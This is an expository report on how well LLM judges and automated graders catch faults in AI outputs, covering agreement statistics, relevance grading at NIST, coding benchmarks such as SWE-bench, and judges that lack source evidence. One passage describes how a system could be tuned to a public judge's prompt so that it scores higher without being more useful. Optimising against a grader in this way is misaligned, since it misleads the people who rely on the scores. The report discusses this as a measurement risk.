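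Even a perfect screening tool would reduce only part of the work in a systematic review. *Prompt engineering of large language models for paper screening in medical meta-analyses* cites estimates that screening takes up to 20% of the time needed for a review and that the labor for one review costs about $141,000. Cutting screening time by 90% would therefore save at most 18% of the total time. The share of cost saved may be smaller. MDedge gives the cost of abstract screening as about $2,500 per review by hand and $100 by language model, a 96% reduction, but the $2,400 saved is less than 2% of $141,000. Reading outputs probably makes up a larger share of the work in AI evaluation, but a team that spends half its evaluation hours writing test cases and investigating failures would still save less than half its total hours by automating the reading.

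### Relevance judgments at NIST

For a team that only wants to score systems, the most useful evidence comes from search engines. Each year, research teams submit search results for a shared set of queries to the Text Retrieval Conference, an evaluation run by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). NIST's assessors read the results and grade how relevant each passage is, and those grades determine how the systems rank. In *A Large-Scale Study of Relevance Assessments with Large Language Models*, Upadhyay, Campos and colleagues (2024) compared this process with three that use a language model. They did so during the 2024 evaluation, to which 19 teams had submitted 77 sets of results.

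The judge was UMBRELA, an open-source tool that reproduces a method from Microsoft's search engine Bing. It gives GPT-4o a query and a passage and asks for a grade from 0 (nothing to do with the query) to 3 (dedicated to the query and containing an answer). For each query, the organizers pooled the top 20 passages from the submitted results, which gave around 300 passages to grade. The assessors worked in three ways:

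- For 27 queries they graded every passage themselves.
- For 29 queries they graded only the passages that UMBRELA had not marked 0, and did not see its grades.
- For 30 queries they graded the same kind of reduced set, but saw UMBRELA's grades and could correct them.

UMBRELA also graded the passages for all 301 queries without human help. The researchers ranked the 77 sets of results by its grades and by the assessors' grades, and the two rankings correlated highly on all three measures of search quality they used. Human help did not appear to bring the ranking closer to the fully manual one, and the researchers conclude that automatic grades can replace manual ones for this purpose.

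Removing the passages that UMBRELA marked 0 cut the number assessors had to read by 38% to 41%. The saving in time may have been smaller, because the removed passages had nothing to do with the query and were presumably the quickest to judge. Assessors who saw UMBRELA's grades may have worked faster than those who didn't, or may have spent extra time deciding whether to overrule them. Fully automatic grading removes all of the reading, but people at NIST still selected the queries, and the comparison with manual grading depended on assessors who had graded 27 queries by hand.

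Although the rankings agreed, UMBRELA graded passages more leniently than the human assessors did. On the 27 queries that people graded in full, the assessors gave a 2 or 3 to an average of 84 passages per query, while UMBRELA gave those grades to 110, about 31% more. A judge that is too lenient toward every system can still put them in the right order, but its grades are not reliable for counting the good passages a system returned or for judging a particular passage.

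The evidence that human help added nothing is weaker than the evidence about rankings. Assessors chose the queries that interested them, and no query received both fully manual and assisted grades, so differences between the three sets of about 30 queries could easily hide a modest benefit. The assessors also could not recover relevant passages that UMBRELA had wrongly discarded, because they never saw them. Human help might have contributed more if the assessors had also read a few of the discarded passages.

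Some researchers object to leaving people out of grading. Ian Soboroff of NIST, one of the study's co-authors, had earlier argued against fully automatic grading but was open to methods that keep a person involved. Charles Clarke and Laura Dietz wrote in the title of a 2024 paper that automatic grading "still can't replace human relevance assessment". *Does UMBRELA Work on Other LLMs?* (2025) examines the narrower question of whether the results depend on the model behind the tool.

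One problem is that evaluation with UMBRELA can be circular. Its prompt is public, so a team could run it on its own search results and move the passages with the highest grades to the top. An automatic evaluation would then give the system a higher score for agreeing with the judge, even if its results were no more useful to people. A high correlation across 77 existing sets of results can't rule this out, because those systems were built before anyone had much reason to tune them to the judge. The correlation also covers good and bad systems together and, as with MT-Bench, agreement is higher when systems differ more in quality. The judge and the assessors may still disagree about which of the top five systems is best, which is often what developers most want to know.

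Both problems would grow as the grader is used more. A team that selects every new version of its product by the same grader's score is tuning the product to that grader, even if unintentionally. Having people grade some of the outputs would show whether the scores still reflect quality.

### What the reported savings leave out

Only the gastroenterology study compared the machine's time with a recorded human time for the whole task, and even there people would have had to check the flagged abstracts afterward. The table lists the main omissions. The accuracy figures for Cao and colleagues come from the published version of their study.

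| Study | Source of the time figures | Reported saving | Accuracy | Human work not counted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Croxford and colleagues | Average physician time from an earlier study, and computing time for one run | 96% less time per evaluation | Correlation of 0.818 with physicians; no catch rate | Scoring guide, up to 1,400 physician ratings, reading of flagged summaries, audits |
| Cao and colleagues | Estimated human hours, apparently from a fixed reading speed | 530 hours reduced to one day for 7,000 articles | Missed 2.3% of relevant articles from abstracts and 3.5% from full texts | Prompt design, retesting, reading of irrelevant articles the model kept |
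| Chung and colleagues | Recorded screening time | Almost 13 hours reduced to 48 minutes | Missed none of 25 trials | Checking 418 flagged abstracts, building the system |
| Upadhyay and colleagues | None; they counted passages | 38% to 41% fewer passages with filtering, all of them with full automation | Similar ranking of systems, but more lenient grades | Query selection, manual grades for comparison |

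## Testing the grader against human labels

To find out how many faults a grader misses, a team has to compare the grader's verdicts with human labels for the same outputs. The team writes down what counts as a fault and has at least two people label a random sample of outputs without seeing the grader's verdicts. It then measures how well the labelers agree, adjusts the grader using one part of the labeled sample, and tests it on the rest.

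### Writing the criteria

Reviewers' criteria tend to change once they start reading. In *Who Validates the Validators?*, Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024) watched nine practitioners use a tool called EvalGen to build graders for a system that picked out the names of well-known people and organizations in tweets. In EvalGen, a language model proposes criteria and writes several scripts or judge prompts for each one. The user marks some outputs as good or bad, and the tool keeps the scripts or prompts that best match those marks. The practitioners needed criteria to grade outputs, but they discovered some of their criteria only by grading, which Shankar and colleagues call criteria drift.

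Five of the nine practitioners wanted to add criteria when they saw a kind of bad output they had not foreseen. The same five also reinterpreted existing criteria. Two of them, for example, first failed any output that included something other than a proper noun, then decided that it was enough if most of the entries were proper nouns. One practitioner twice marked an output as bad only to be consistent with earlier marks.

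Labels collected while the criteria are still changing follow more than one standard. A grader that applies the final standard perfectly will seem to make mistakes on the outputs people read first. To avoid this, reviewers can read a few dozen outputs, write the criteria, and then label a fresh set. If the criteria change again, they need to relabel the earlier outputs. Shankar and colleagues doubt that criteria ever settle completely, because criteria depend on which outputs people see, and a new model may fail in new ways. Their participants had at most 40 minutes with the tool, so the study can't show how long the criteria would have kept changing.

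### Labeling the outputs

In *FinTrace* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents that carry out financial tasks, two people scored each item independently, with the scoring guide on screen and no indication of which model had produced the output. The paper reports how well the two people agreed with each other and how well the LLM judge agreed with their consensus. However, each model had its own pair of raters, so a strict pair could have made a model look worse than it was.

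*Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (2026) used a third person to settle large disagreements between two raters and dropped items that had no clear answer. Dropping unclear items gives cleaner reference labels, but it makes the test easier than the real job, where the grader will have to judge unclear outputs too. A team can keep the unclear items and report results with and without them.

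If two careful people often disagree, some of the grader's apparent mistakes may come from the criteria. *Enhancing LLM-Based Data Annotation with Error Decomposition* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to estimate how many. Once the reference labels are final, two new people label a small sample using the same instructions as the model. If they make the same kinds of mistake as the model, the task is probably ambiguous. The paper also separates mistakes of one step on a rating scale from larger ones, because a single agreement score doesn't show the difference.

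Their formula attributes a share *h* ÷ (*h* + *m*) of the model's mistakes to the task, where *h* is the human error rate and *m* is the model's. If the new raters and the model each get 20% of the outputs wrong, the formula attributes only half of the model's mistakes to the task. The split is at best a rough guide, since the model did no worse than the raters in this case.

### Tuning and testing on different outputs

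Once the outputs are labeled, the team will usually rewrite the grader's prompt until its verdicts match the human ones. Testing the final prompt on the same outputs would overstate its accuracy. Suppose ten prompts, each of which catches 85% of faults in the long run, are tested on the same 20 faulty outputs. If their misses were unrelated, the best of the ten would catch at least 19 of the 20 in about 85% of such tests. A team that chose this prompt would then report a catch rate of 95% or more for a grader whose true rate is 85%. Real prompts tend to miss some of the same faults, which reduces the exaggeration but doesn't remove it.

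To test the grader fairly, a team can set aside some labeled outputs and not use them until the grader is finished, as Croxford and colleagues did with 40 of their 200 medical summaries. If the team changes the prompt after seeing the result, those outputs have become tuning data, and it needs new ones for the next test.

A very small tuning set may also produce a poor grader. Shankar and colleagues gave EvalGen 16 marked outputs for each of two applications, then compared the graders it chose with human labels on the full sets of outputs. The graders caught 33% of the bad outputs in one application and 73% in the other, where they also rejected 39% of the good ones. The models are now old, but a team that checked the graders only against the 16 marked outputs could have missed how weak they were.

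### Why overall agreement misleads

In the example batch, the grader flags 85 faulty outputs and passes 1,710 sound ones, so it matches the reference labels on 1,795 of 2,000 outputs, or 89.75%. A grader that passed everything would match the labels on all 1,900 sound outputs, or 95% of the batch, but would catch none of the 100 faulty ones.

Cohen's kappa corrects for this by subtracting chance agreement:

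κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) ÷ (1 − *p*ₑ)

Here *p*ₒ is the observed agreement and *p*ₑ is the agreement expected if each rater assigned verdicts at random while keeping its own totals for each verdict. The grader flags 13.75% of outputs, and 5% are faulty. By chance, the two raters would agree on "faulty" for 0.1375 × 0.05 of the outputs and on "sound" for 0.8625 × 0.95, for a total of 0.826. Kappa is therefore (0.8975 − 0.826) ÷ (1 − 0.826), or 0.41. For the grader that passes everything, observed and chance agreement are both 0.95, so kappa is 0.

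Kappa identifies the useless grader, but it also depends on how common faults are. The example grader's kappa would rise from 0.41 to 0.75 if half the outputs were faulty, even if it still caught 85% of faulty outputs and raised false alarms on 10% of sound ones. The same grader would therefore miss a target of "kappa above 0.6" on the original batch and meet it on this one.

Some researchers avoid kappa for this reason. *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (2026) omits it because kappa can collapse on sets where one label dominates, and reports raw agreement and two other coefficients, PABAK and Gwet's AC1. Neither coefficient would help the example team, because both give a higher score to the grader that passes everything, which catches no errors, than to the example grader. PABAK is twice the agreement minus one, so it gives the example grader 0.80 and the grader that passes everything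 0.90. AC1 gives them 0.88 and 0.95.

Published kappas vary widely. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) found values from 0.59 to 0.88 in ten studies, and the study at 0.59 had 80% raw agreement. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested 21 models as judges and found that raw agreement on MT-Bench was 34 to 41 points higher than kappa. Part of that gap probably comes from ties, which their agreement figure leaves out and their kappa appears to include. With two equally common labels and no ties, 85% agreement would give a kappa of 0.70, but they found about 0.5. On RewardBench, which has no ties, the average gap was only 10 points.

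In a comparison of 21 judge models across benchmarks, Llama 3.3 70B ranked fifth on MT-Bench, where people had chosen the answer they preferred, and twentieth on JudgeBench, where the labels record which answer is objectively correct. Eleven of the models moved by four places or more between benchmarks. For a team choosing a judge, a good result on somebody else's benchmark therefore can't replace a test on the team's own outputs.

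Agreement with human labels can differ just as much between criteria. *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations of Model Responses* (2026) tested three LLM judges on replies to users showing signs of psychosis. The seven criteria included whether a reply validated a delusion and whether it failed to refer the user for help. Overall kappa with the human consensus was between 0.56 and 0.75, but for single criteria it ranged from 0.34 to 1.00. Pooling the criteria would hide those on which a judge agreed poorly with the human consensus.

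Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025), in *Balanced Accuracy*, recommend a measure that doesn't change with the error rate. Balanced accuracy is the average of the catch rate and the share of sound outputs that the grader passes. They give an example of two judges tested on 1,000 outputs, 83 of them faulty:

| | Agreement with labels | Balanced accuracy | Faults missed | False alarms |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
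| Judge A | 85% | 0.81 | 20 | 133 |
| Judge B | 90% | 0.75 | 36 | 69 |

Judge B has higher raw agreement with the human labels, but it misses almost twice as many faults as judge A, which has higher balanced accuracy. At six minutes per output, people would spend eight more hours reading the outputs flagged by judge A than those flagged by judge B, and would find 16 more faults, or one for every extra half hour. Most teams would spend half an hour to find a fault that could hurt someone, but few would do so to find a clumsy sentence.

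Balanced accuracy is the wrong basis for this choice because it gives the catch rate and the false alarm rate equal weight, however serious each kind of error is. Collot and colleagues want a single number because two can leave it unclear which grader is better. They mainly want to compare how often different models misbehave, and a single number suits that purpose. A team that uses its grader to catch faults should report the two rates separately, with the counts behind them.

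### A judge of legal answers

A table in *Beyond Case Law* (Chae, Yeom and colleagues, 2026) shows how much the two rates can add to an agreement figure. The researchers built a benchmark from questions people had sent to South Korea's National Fire Agency about fire-safety law. They gave the judge, GPT-4o, each question, the agency's official answer and a model's answer. It had to return 1 if the model's answer was factually correct and sufficiently complete, and 0 otherwise. To check the judge, two of the researchers independently rated answers written by GPT-4o, with the official answer and the relevant laws in front of them. Their kappa with each other was 0.88.

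| Share of all answers | People: correct | People: incorrect |
|---|---:|---:|
| Judge: correct | 61.2% | 0.9% |
| Judge: incorrect | 10.8% | 27.1% |

The judge and the raters agreed on 88.3% of the answers, slightly less than in the example batch, but the judge caught 97% of the incorrect answers, compared with 85% for the example grader. The raters found 28.0% of the answers incorrect, and the judge passed about 3% of these (0.9% of all answers). They found the other 72.0% correct, and the judge failed 15% of these (10.8% of all answers). The judge's main drawback was extra reading, since 28% of the answers it failed were correct.

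If the raters read one answer to each of the benchmark's 876 questions, the 3% represents only about eight wrongly passed answers, so the true rate could be anywhere between about 2% and 6%. Chae and colleagues found that the judge was often too strict when the official answer was short, because it marked down answers that contained more detail. To reduce these errors, a team could try telling the judge that correct extra detail is acceptable, then check that it still catches as many wrong answers.

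The next table applies the legal judge's error rates to the example batch, though these rates might differ on work other than legal answers.

| Grader on the example batch | Agreement | Kappa | False passes | False alarms |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Example grader | 89.75% | 0.41 | 15 | 190 |
| Legal judge's error rates | 85.6% | 0.35 | 3 | 285 |
| Passes everything | 95% | 0 | 100 | 0 |

A grader with the legal judge's rates would let through three faulty outputs instead of 15, but people would spend about 11 more hours reading flagged outputs. It would still score lower than the example grader on both agreement and kappa, because when faults are rare, the extra false alarms lower both measures much more than the extra faults caught raise them.

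### Finding enough faulty outputs

Only the faulty outputs in a test provide information about the catch rate. The number needed for a margin of error *m* around a catch rate *p*, at the usual 95% confidence, is roughly:

*n* = 1.96² × *p*(1 − *p*) ÷ *m*²

Measuring a catch rate near 85% to within seven percentage points requires 100 faulty outputs. At an error rate of 5%, the team would have to label about 2,000 random outputs to find that many, which is the whole example batch. Labeling them would take one person 200 hours, or 400 hours in total if two people each labeled every output. The grader saves a net of about 120 hours per release, so having two people label would use up the savings from more than three releases. Halving the margin would require four times as many outputs.

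A smaller random sample measures the grader's false alarm rate much better than its catch rate. Among 200 random outputs, about ten would be faulty. If the grader caught nine of them, its true catch rate could be anything from about 55% to nearly 100%, so the team would learn very little about how many faults will get through. The other 190 or so outputs would be sound, which is enough to measure the false alarm rate to within about four points and estimate how much extra reading to expect.

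**Known past failures** are the obvious source of more faulty outputs. Two people could label a set of 100 past failures and 100 sound outputs in 40 hours, which is four releases' worth of the 10 hours per release budgeted earlier. But failures that somebody noticed are probably easier to spot than the ones nobody did. If an earlier version of the grader found them, the new version will probably catch them too, and the measured catch rate will be too high. The failures may also come from an older model with different weaknesses.

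**Planted errors** are mistakes that a team deliberately puts into sound outputs, for example by changing a dose or deleting a warning. The team knows the right verdict in advance and can make as many errors of each kind as it needs. But the test covers only the kinds of error that someone thought of, and an edited sentence may contradict the text around it, which makes the error easier to spot. A grader that misses obvious planted errors isn't ready, and even one that catches them all may miss natural errors.

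**Oversampling with reweighting** uses real outputs from the current system, but people label a larger share of the ones likely to be faulty. Suppose the example team labels 100 of the 275 flagged outputs and 300 of the 1,725 passed ones. It should find about 31 faults in the flagged group and two or three in the passed group. The raw counts give a catch rate of about 92%, which is too high because the team read a larger share of the flagged outputs.

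To correct this, the team weights each labeled output by the number of outputs it represents, which is 2.75 for a flagged output and 5.75 for a passed one. This brings the expected catch rate back to 85%. The estimate is still very imprecise. If the flagged sample contained 31 faults, the estimated catch rate would be 94% with one fault in the passed sample and 75% with five.

The test set doesn't need equal numbers of sound and faulty outputs. Collot and colleagues point out that discarding sound outputs to balance the two groups wastes expensive labels, while adding faulty ones makes the test set less like the outputs the grader will grade in use. They also recommend including outputs from several models, since a grader may make different mistakes on each model's outputs.

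Another way to reduce human labeling is to use other language models to choose which outputs people label. In the method proposed in *Metric Match* (Unell, Boneh and colleagues, 2026), several models score every output. The program then draws 20 random subsets and picks the one on which the judge's agreement with the other models is closest to its agreement with them on the full set. People label only that subset. Across 15 datasets, this method needed 32.5% fewer labels than random selection for the same accuracy.

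With this method, the estimate is no longer guaranteed to be right on average. The method works only if a subset that reflects how the models agree with each other also reflects how the judge agrees with people. Unell and colleagues tested it on correlations between scores, so it may not save labels when a team needs to estimate the catch rate for rare faults.

### Whether the grader could replace a reviewer

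An agreement score doesn't tell a team how much agreement is enough. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, suggest asking whether the model represents a group of reviewers about as well as one of its own members does. The test needs at least three people, and they recommend having them label 50 to 100 outputs. With reviewers A, B and C, it works as follows:

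1. Leave out A. For each output, calculate what share of the remaining reviewers gave the same label as the model, and what share gave the same label as A.
2. Find the proportion of outputs on which the model's share was at least as high as A's, called ρᶠ, and the proportion on which A's was at least as high as the model's, called ρʰ. Ties count toward both.
3. Run a statistical test of whether ρᶠ is greater than ρʰ − ε. The allowance ε reflects how much cheaper the model is than a person. Calderon and colleagues suggest 0.2 if the reviewers are experts, 0.15 if they are trained workers and 0.1 if they are crowd workers.
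4. Repeat the comparison for B and C, and correct the results for having run several tests.
5. The model passes if it succeeds against at least half of the reviewers.

Calderon and colleagues ran this test on ten datasets with six models, all now outdated. On nine of the datasets, at least one model passed with some form of prompt. No model passed on MT-Bench, the benchmark whose 85% agreement figure helped make LLM judges popular.

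The basic test has a serious flaw when faults are rare, because a grader can pass it without catching any of them. Suppose three reviewers agree perfectly on 100 outputs, five of them faulty, and the grader marks every output as faultless. It ties with each reviewer on 95 outputs and loses on five, so ρᶠ is 0.95 and ρʰ is 1. The gap of 0.05 is well within even the strictest recommended value of ε, 0.1, so the grader passes the test.

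Calderon and colleagues acknowledge the problem, and a version of it occurred in their own data. In a dataset of summaries, 89% of the consensus scores for factual consistency were 5 out of 5. Mistral 7B, a small model, passed on that criterion because it also gave mostly 5s. Across all the criteria in the dataset, its scores correlated only weakly with the reviewers' scores (0.12).

Their remedy is to weight each output by how rare its label is. The five faulty outputs in the example would then count as much as the 95 sound ones, ρᶠ would fall to 0.5, and the grader that passes everything would fail. But the weighted set contains only as much information as about 19 equally weighted outputs, so a team whose outputs are rarely faulty still has to find more faulty ones.

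The test also requires the same people to label every output, which is often impractical. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026), published in November, describes a version that doesn't. It repeatedly draws a random set of outputs, takes three human labels for each, and replaces one of the three with the model's label. The model passes if the replacement increases disagreement by no more than about 10%. The measure of agreement corrects for chance, so a grader that marks every output as a pass would do badly. In the example with three perfect reviewers, such a grader would reduce agreement from 1 to about 0.48.

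Omar and colleagues tested 18 models on 20 datasets. The models passed in 71 of 201 combinations of model and dataset, or in 95 with the best prompt for each. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the most successful, passed on 16 of the 20 datasets with at least one prompt. About 100 outputs were often enough for the test. On an image dataset with known correct answers, eight of the nine model and prompt combinations that were at least as accurate as people passed, and none of the 36 less accurate ones did. Omar and colleagues advise against using the test when human agreement is below 0.2, because a model that answers at random can pass when agreement is below 0.1.

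Neither version can reveal faults that the grader and the reviewers both miss, because the two don't disagree about them. Passing also doesn't guarantee any particular catch rate, since a grader that misses 30% of faults can pass if a typical reviewer misses 30% too. A team that needs to catch 95% of faults has to test the grader on outputs whose faults it has identified more reliably than the same reviewers would. For example, it can plant errors or have experts check every claim against its source.

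## Errors that graders let through

The 15 false passes in the example batch could have several causes, and each needs a different fix. A stronger grading model may help if the outputs were too difficult for the current one to judge, but it won't help if nobody wrote down the criterion that the outputs failed, or if the grader never received the document that would have exposed the mistake.

### Faults that no test covers

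Test scripts show the effect of a missing criterion most clearly, because they check only what somebody wrote into them. SWE-bench Verified, a widely used benchmark, consists of 500 real problems from open-source software projects. An AI agent changes the code to fix a problem, and a script tests the result. Each project has maintainers, who decide which changes it accepts. In a March 2026 study, METR had four maintainers from three of the benchmark's projects review 296 changes written by five AI models, without telling them whether a person or an AI had written each change. Of the 296 changes, 265 had passed the tests.

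Because reviewers can be inconsistent, METR also resubmitted 47 human-written changes that the projects had already accepted. The maintainers approved only 68% of them. METR therefore divided each AI model's approval rate by 0.68, so that a model would score 100% if the maintainers approved its changes as often as the human ones. Even after this adjustment, the maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI changes that had passed the tests. On average, the models scored 24 percentage points higher on the tests than with the maintainers.

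The adjustment is uncertain because it rests on only 47 human changes. The true approval rate for human changes could be anywhere from about 55% to 80%, which would put the share of rejected AI changes at roughly 40% to 60%. METR's margins of error don't include this uncertainty. Fussiness over small details does not seem to explain the gap, since METR got similar results when it counted as a pass every change that maintainers rated more than 80% of the way to acceptable.

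Some rejected changes were verbose or ignored the project's conventions, which the tests were never meant to check. Others broke unrelated code or failed to fix the original problem. If a test passes a change that doesn't fix the original problem, it doesn't fully cover even the fault it was written to detect.

The agents had one attempt and no feedback, whereas human developers usually revise their work after a review. METR thinks better instructions could fix many of the quality problems. The newest model in the study dates from late 2025, so the rejection rate may differ for current agents.

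METR's *Research Update*, an earlier study from August 2025, recorded the missing criteria in more detail. Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 tasks from two large open-source projects, and 38% of its attempts passed the tests. METR's researchers reviewed 15 attempts by hand and judged that none was ready to merge. The table shows how often they found each problem.

| Problem found by hand | 4 attempts that passed the tests | 11 attempts that failed the tests |
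|---|---:|---:|
| Main function missing or incorrect | 25% | 100% |
| Too few tests for the new code | 100% | 91% |
| Documentation missing or below standard | 75% | 89% |
| Formatting or typing errors | 75% | 73% |
| Other problems with code quality | 50% | 64% |

Problems other than errors in the main function were about as common in passing attempts as in failing ones. Four passing attempts are too few for a firm conclusion, but in this sample a pass was weak evidence about anything the tests didn't cover. The passing attempts were still useful, since METR estimated that a person would need 26 minutes to finish one, about a third of the time the average task had taken its original developer.

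An LLM judge can miss faults in the same way if its scoring guide is incomplete. Suppose that 50 of the outputs counted as sound in the example batch are accurate but far too technical for their readers, and that the guide doesn't cover this fault. The grader would flag about five of them by accident, because it flags 10% of sound outputs. False passes would rise from 15 to 60, and the true catch rate would be 60% (90 of 150). A test against human labels would still show a catch rate of 85% if the labelers followed the same guide.

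### Tests that reject correct work

A test can also be too strict. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* audits SWE-Bench Pro, a harder coding benchmark with 731 public tasks. An automated filter flagged 286 tasks as possibly broken. AI agents supervised by a researcher investigated the flagged tasks and found 200 broken (27% of the benchmark). In a second review, five software engineers examined each flagged task, and this review found 249 broken (34%).

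Some tests enforced details that the instructions never mentioned, so they rejected code that worked. Some instructions left out requirements that a model could not reasonably have guessed. Other tests checked so little that an incomplete fix could pass. The engineers chose weak coverage as the main problem in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, compared with 4.1% in the agent-assisted review. If the engineers were right, the agents missed many of the tests that let faulty work through. Both reviews covered only the flagged tasks, so others may also be broken.

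OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks are broken. The best score had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. A model that solved every sound task and failed every broken one would score only about 70%, so about ten points of the top score must have come from broken tasks.

Careful screening of tests seems to reduce wrongful rejections. For SWE-bench Verified, people removed tests that would reject valid fixes. When METR's maintainers reviewed 31 AI changes that had failed the remaining tests, they found valid fixes for only one of the 27 problems. With so few problems, the true share with wrongly rejected fixes could be nearly 20%.

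LLM judges can also be too strict. In *Legal Research Bench* (2026), Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 agreed with human experts about equally well (kappa of 0.73 and 0.72). But Gemini wrongly failed more than three items for every one it wrongly passed, while GPT-5.4's ratio was 1.3 to 1. The benchmark uses GPT-5.4, partly because its overall pass rate was closest to the experts'. A team that wants to catch faults might prefer the stricter judge, as long as people read what it flags. In a benchmark, people don't usually review rejected answers, so wrongful rejections lower the tested model's score.

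### Evidence the grader never saw

A grader can have the right criterion but lack the information needed to apply it. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak, 2026) describes a user who asked what it would cost to add a second floor to a house. An AI system retrieved three passages and answered that they didn't contain enough information. A grader that saw only the answer found nothing wrong with it in three runs. When the grader also received the passages, it flagged the answer, because one of them gave a price range per square foot.

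The researchers had three judges assess 1,100 claims that people had labeled as supported or unsupported by a document. Each judge assessed the claims with and without the documents. Balanced accuracy was between 0.565 and 0.587 without the documents, where chance is 0.5, and between 0.775 and 0.795 with them. The most expensive judge, Claude Opus 4.8, costs 10 to 17 times as much as the cheapest, Gemini 2.5 Flash, but every judge did far better with the documents than any judge did without them. A model with more general knowledge might recognize more false claims about public facts without the documents, but that knowledge wouldn't help it check claims about a company's private records.

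Missing evidence can also cause false alarms. When Gemini 2.5 Flash checked news summaries without the original articles, it flagged 93% of the faulty sentences but also 80% of the correct ones. With the articles, it flagged 84% of the faulty sentences and 31% of the correct ones. A team that measured only the share of faulty sentences flagged would conclude that the articles had made Gemini a worse judge. These percentages are less certain than the results for claims, because the researchers used another language model to decide whether the problems Gemini reported matched the errors that people had marked.

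A reference answer is not always a good substitute for the source. In the news test, adding a correct human-written summary to the article raised false alarms from 31% to 70%. Kumar and colleagues suggest that the judge treated accurate sentences as unsupported when the reference summary did not mention them. The reference helped on questions with a single correct answer, where balanced accuracy was 0.645 with neither source nor reference, 0.852 with the source and 0.919 with the reference. Similarly, Zheng and colleagues found earlier that GPT-4 accepted fewer wrong answers to math questions when it had a solution to compare them with.

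With only the three source sentences closest to each claim, about 11% of the text, the judge found 98% as many errors as it did with the full source, though it raised slightly more false alarms. Requiring it to cite a numbered source sentence for each complaint cut false alarms from 3.36 to 2.88 per error-free answer and hardly changed the number of errors it found. But giving it a source from the wrong item raised false alarms well above the level with no source. On long-document summaries, supplying the source raised balanced accuracy only from 0.689 to 0.700, so a judge may have the evidence and still fail to use it.

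A judge without the right evidence can also make outputs worse if a system revises them based on its feedback. In a test of instruction following, the original responses met 84% of their requirements. They met 70% after one revision based on a judge that saw only the response, and 87% when the researchers simply told the model to revise its work. The damage was nearly as great when the judge saw the user's request but not the specific requirements. Few real judges would be denied the entire request, but they could miss requirements that are in a system prompt, the developer's standing instructions to the model.

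The researchers derived many of their predictions from a general theory of control systems and wrote them down before running the experiments. Only 32 of the 81 predictions they tested met the numerical threshold set in advance, so the measurements are better supported than the theory.

Omissions are another fault that may not be visible in the output. *Artificial Authority* (Genovese, Hegstrom et al., 2026), a review of LLM judges in healthcare, describes a study in which five open-weight models judged 1,080 answers to patients' questions. The models matched the experts' labels 97.6% of the time on whether an answer agreed with the scientific consensus, but only 68% of the time on whether it left something out. Detecting an omission requires knowing what the answer should contain, so giving the judge a checklist for each question might help. The 97.6% is less impressive than it looks because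 serious faults were rare in these answers.

### Questions the grader cannot answer

Some graders can't tell whether an answer is right even when they have all the material they need. *JudgeBench* (Tan, Zhuang and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 350 pairs of answers to hard questions in general knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and coding. GPT-4o wrote both answers in each pair, one correct and one wrong, so differences in style between models couldn't reveal which was wrong. Each grader compared every pair in both orders and was scored as correct only if its two verdicts together favored the correct answer.

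GPT-4o chose the correct answer in 57% of pairs, and the best judge, o3-mini at its highest reasoning setting, did so in 81%. The researchers compare these results with 50% for random guessing. But under their scoring rule, a judge that tossed a coin separately for each order of the two answers would succeed only 25% of the time, so GPT-4o did better than guessing.

Models were generally about as good at judging the answers as at solving the problems. GPT-4o solved 55% of the problems and Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 65%, and they scored 57% and 64% as judges. The pattern differed by subject. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 88% of the coding problems but identified the correct program in only 64% of the coding pairs, and the other three models compared also judged code less well than they wrote it. A model that can write working code may still overlook a bug in someone else's, which is a good reason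 to run the code as well.

Current judges score much higher. Subramanian (2026), in *To Jev or Not to Jev*, reports these results for the same 350 pairs:

| Judge | Correct choices |
|---|---:|
| Claude Opus 5.5, with reasoning | 94.7% |
| GPT-5.6, with reasoning | 93.1% |
| GPT-5.6, without reasoning | 84.4% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 70.1% |

These figures average the results for the two orders, which is more lenient than the original scoring, so they aren't directly comparable with the 81% for o3-mini. They do show how much the model and settings matter. Turning off GPT-5.6's reasoning to save money would more than double its share of wrong choices, from 7% to 16%.

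Even 94.7% may overstate how well a judge would do on a current model's outputs. The wrong answers in JudgeBench are mistakes that GPT-4o made in 2024, and newer models tend to fail on harder questions. When Tan and colleagues built a second set of pairs from answers by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then the stronger model, every judge they tested did worse. Claude's score fell the most, from 64% to 45%. Any pairwise test also gives the judge an advantage over a grader that checks outputs one at a time, because the judge can assume that one of the two answers is wrong.

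A reference answer can make up for much of a judge's weakness on questions like these. Subramanian tested 14 decision models, a cheaper kind of grader that returns a probability for each permitted verdict without writing any text. Jev, one of the 14, chose correctly in 82% of the pairs on its own and in 91% when it could compare each answer with one from GPT-5.6. Eleven of the 14 scored between 90% and 93% with the reference answer. However, a grader that relies on GPT-5.6's answer will probably repeat any mistakes in it.

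### Polished writing and middling scores

When quality is a matter of degree, a grader may give too much weight to obvious features such as length. OpRaise's *AI in University Assessment* reports on a Cambridge-led project that tested this with 761 psychology essays from three British universities. The researchers compared the official marks with those from Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, and with a weighted average of the three models' marks.

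| University | Essays | Same degree class as human markers | Average difference in marks (out of 100) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Cambridge | 133 | 63% | 5.2 |
| Nottingham | 172 | 53% | 5.2 |
| Manchester Metropolitan | 456 | 35% | 8.3 |

These results are for the weighted average, with the best prompt for each model. The researchers chose those prompts from 27 options using a fifth of the essays, then reported results for all 761, so the figures may make the models look slightly better than they are. The difference between universities is much larger than any bias from this choice, so a department that relied on the Cambridge result could be badly wrong about its own essays.

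The models gave higher marks to essays that were longer or had a wider vocabulary, more complex sentences or more connecting words. The effects were small, but the human marks were almost unrelated to these features. The problem also affects newer models. In Subramanian's tests, GPT-5.6 without reasoning was about 11 percentage points less accurate at choosing the better of two answers when the worse one was more elaborate. Accuracy fell by between 15 and 33 points for most of the decision models.

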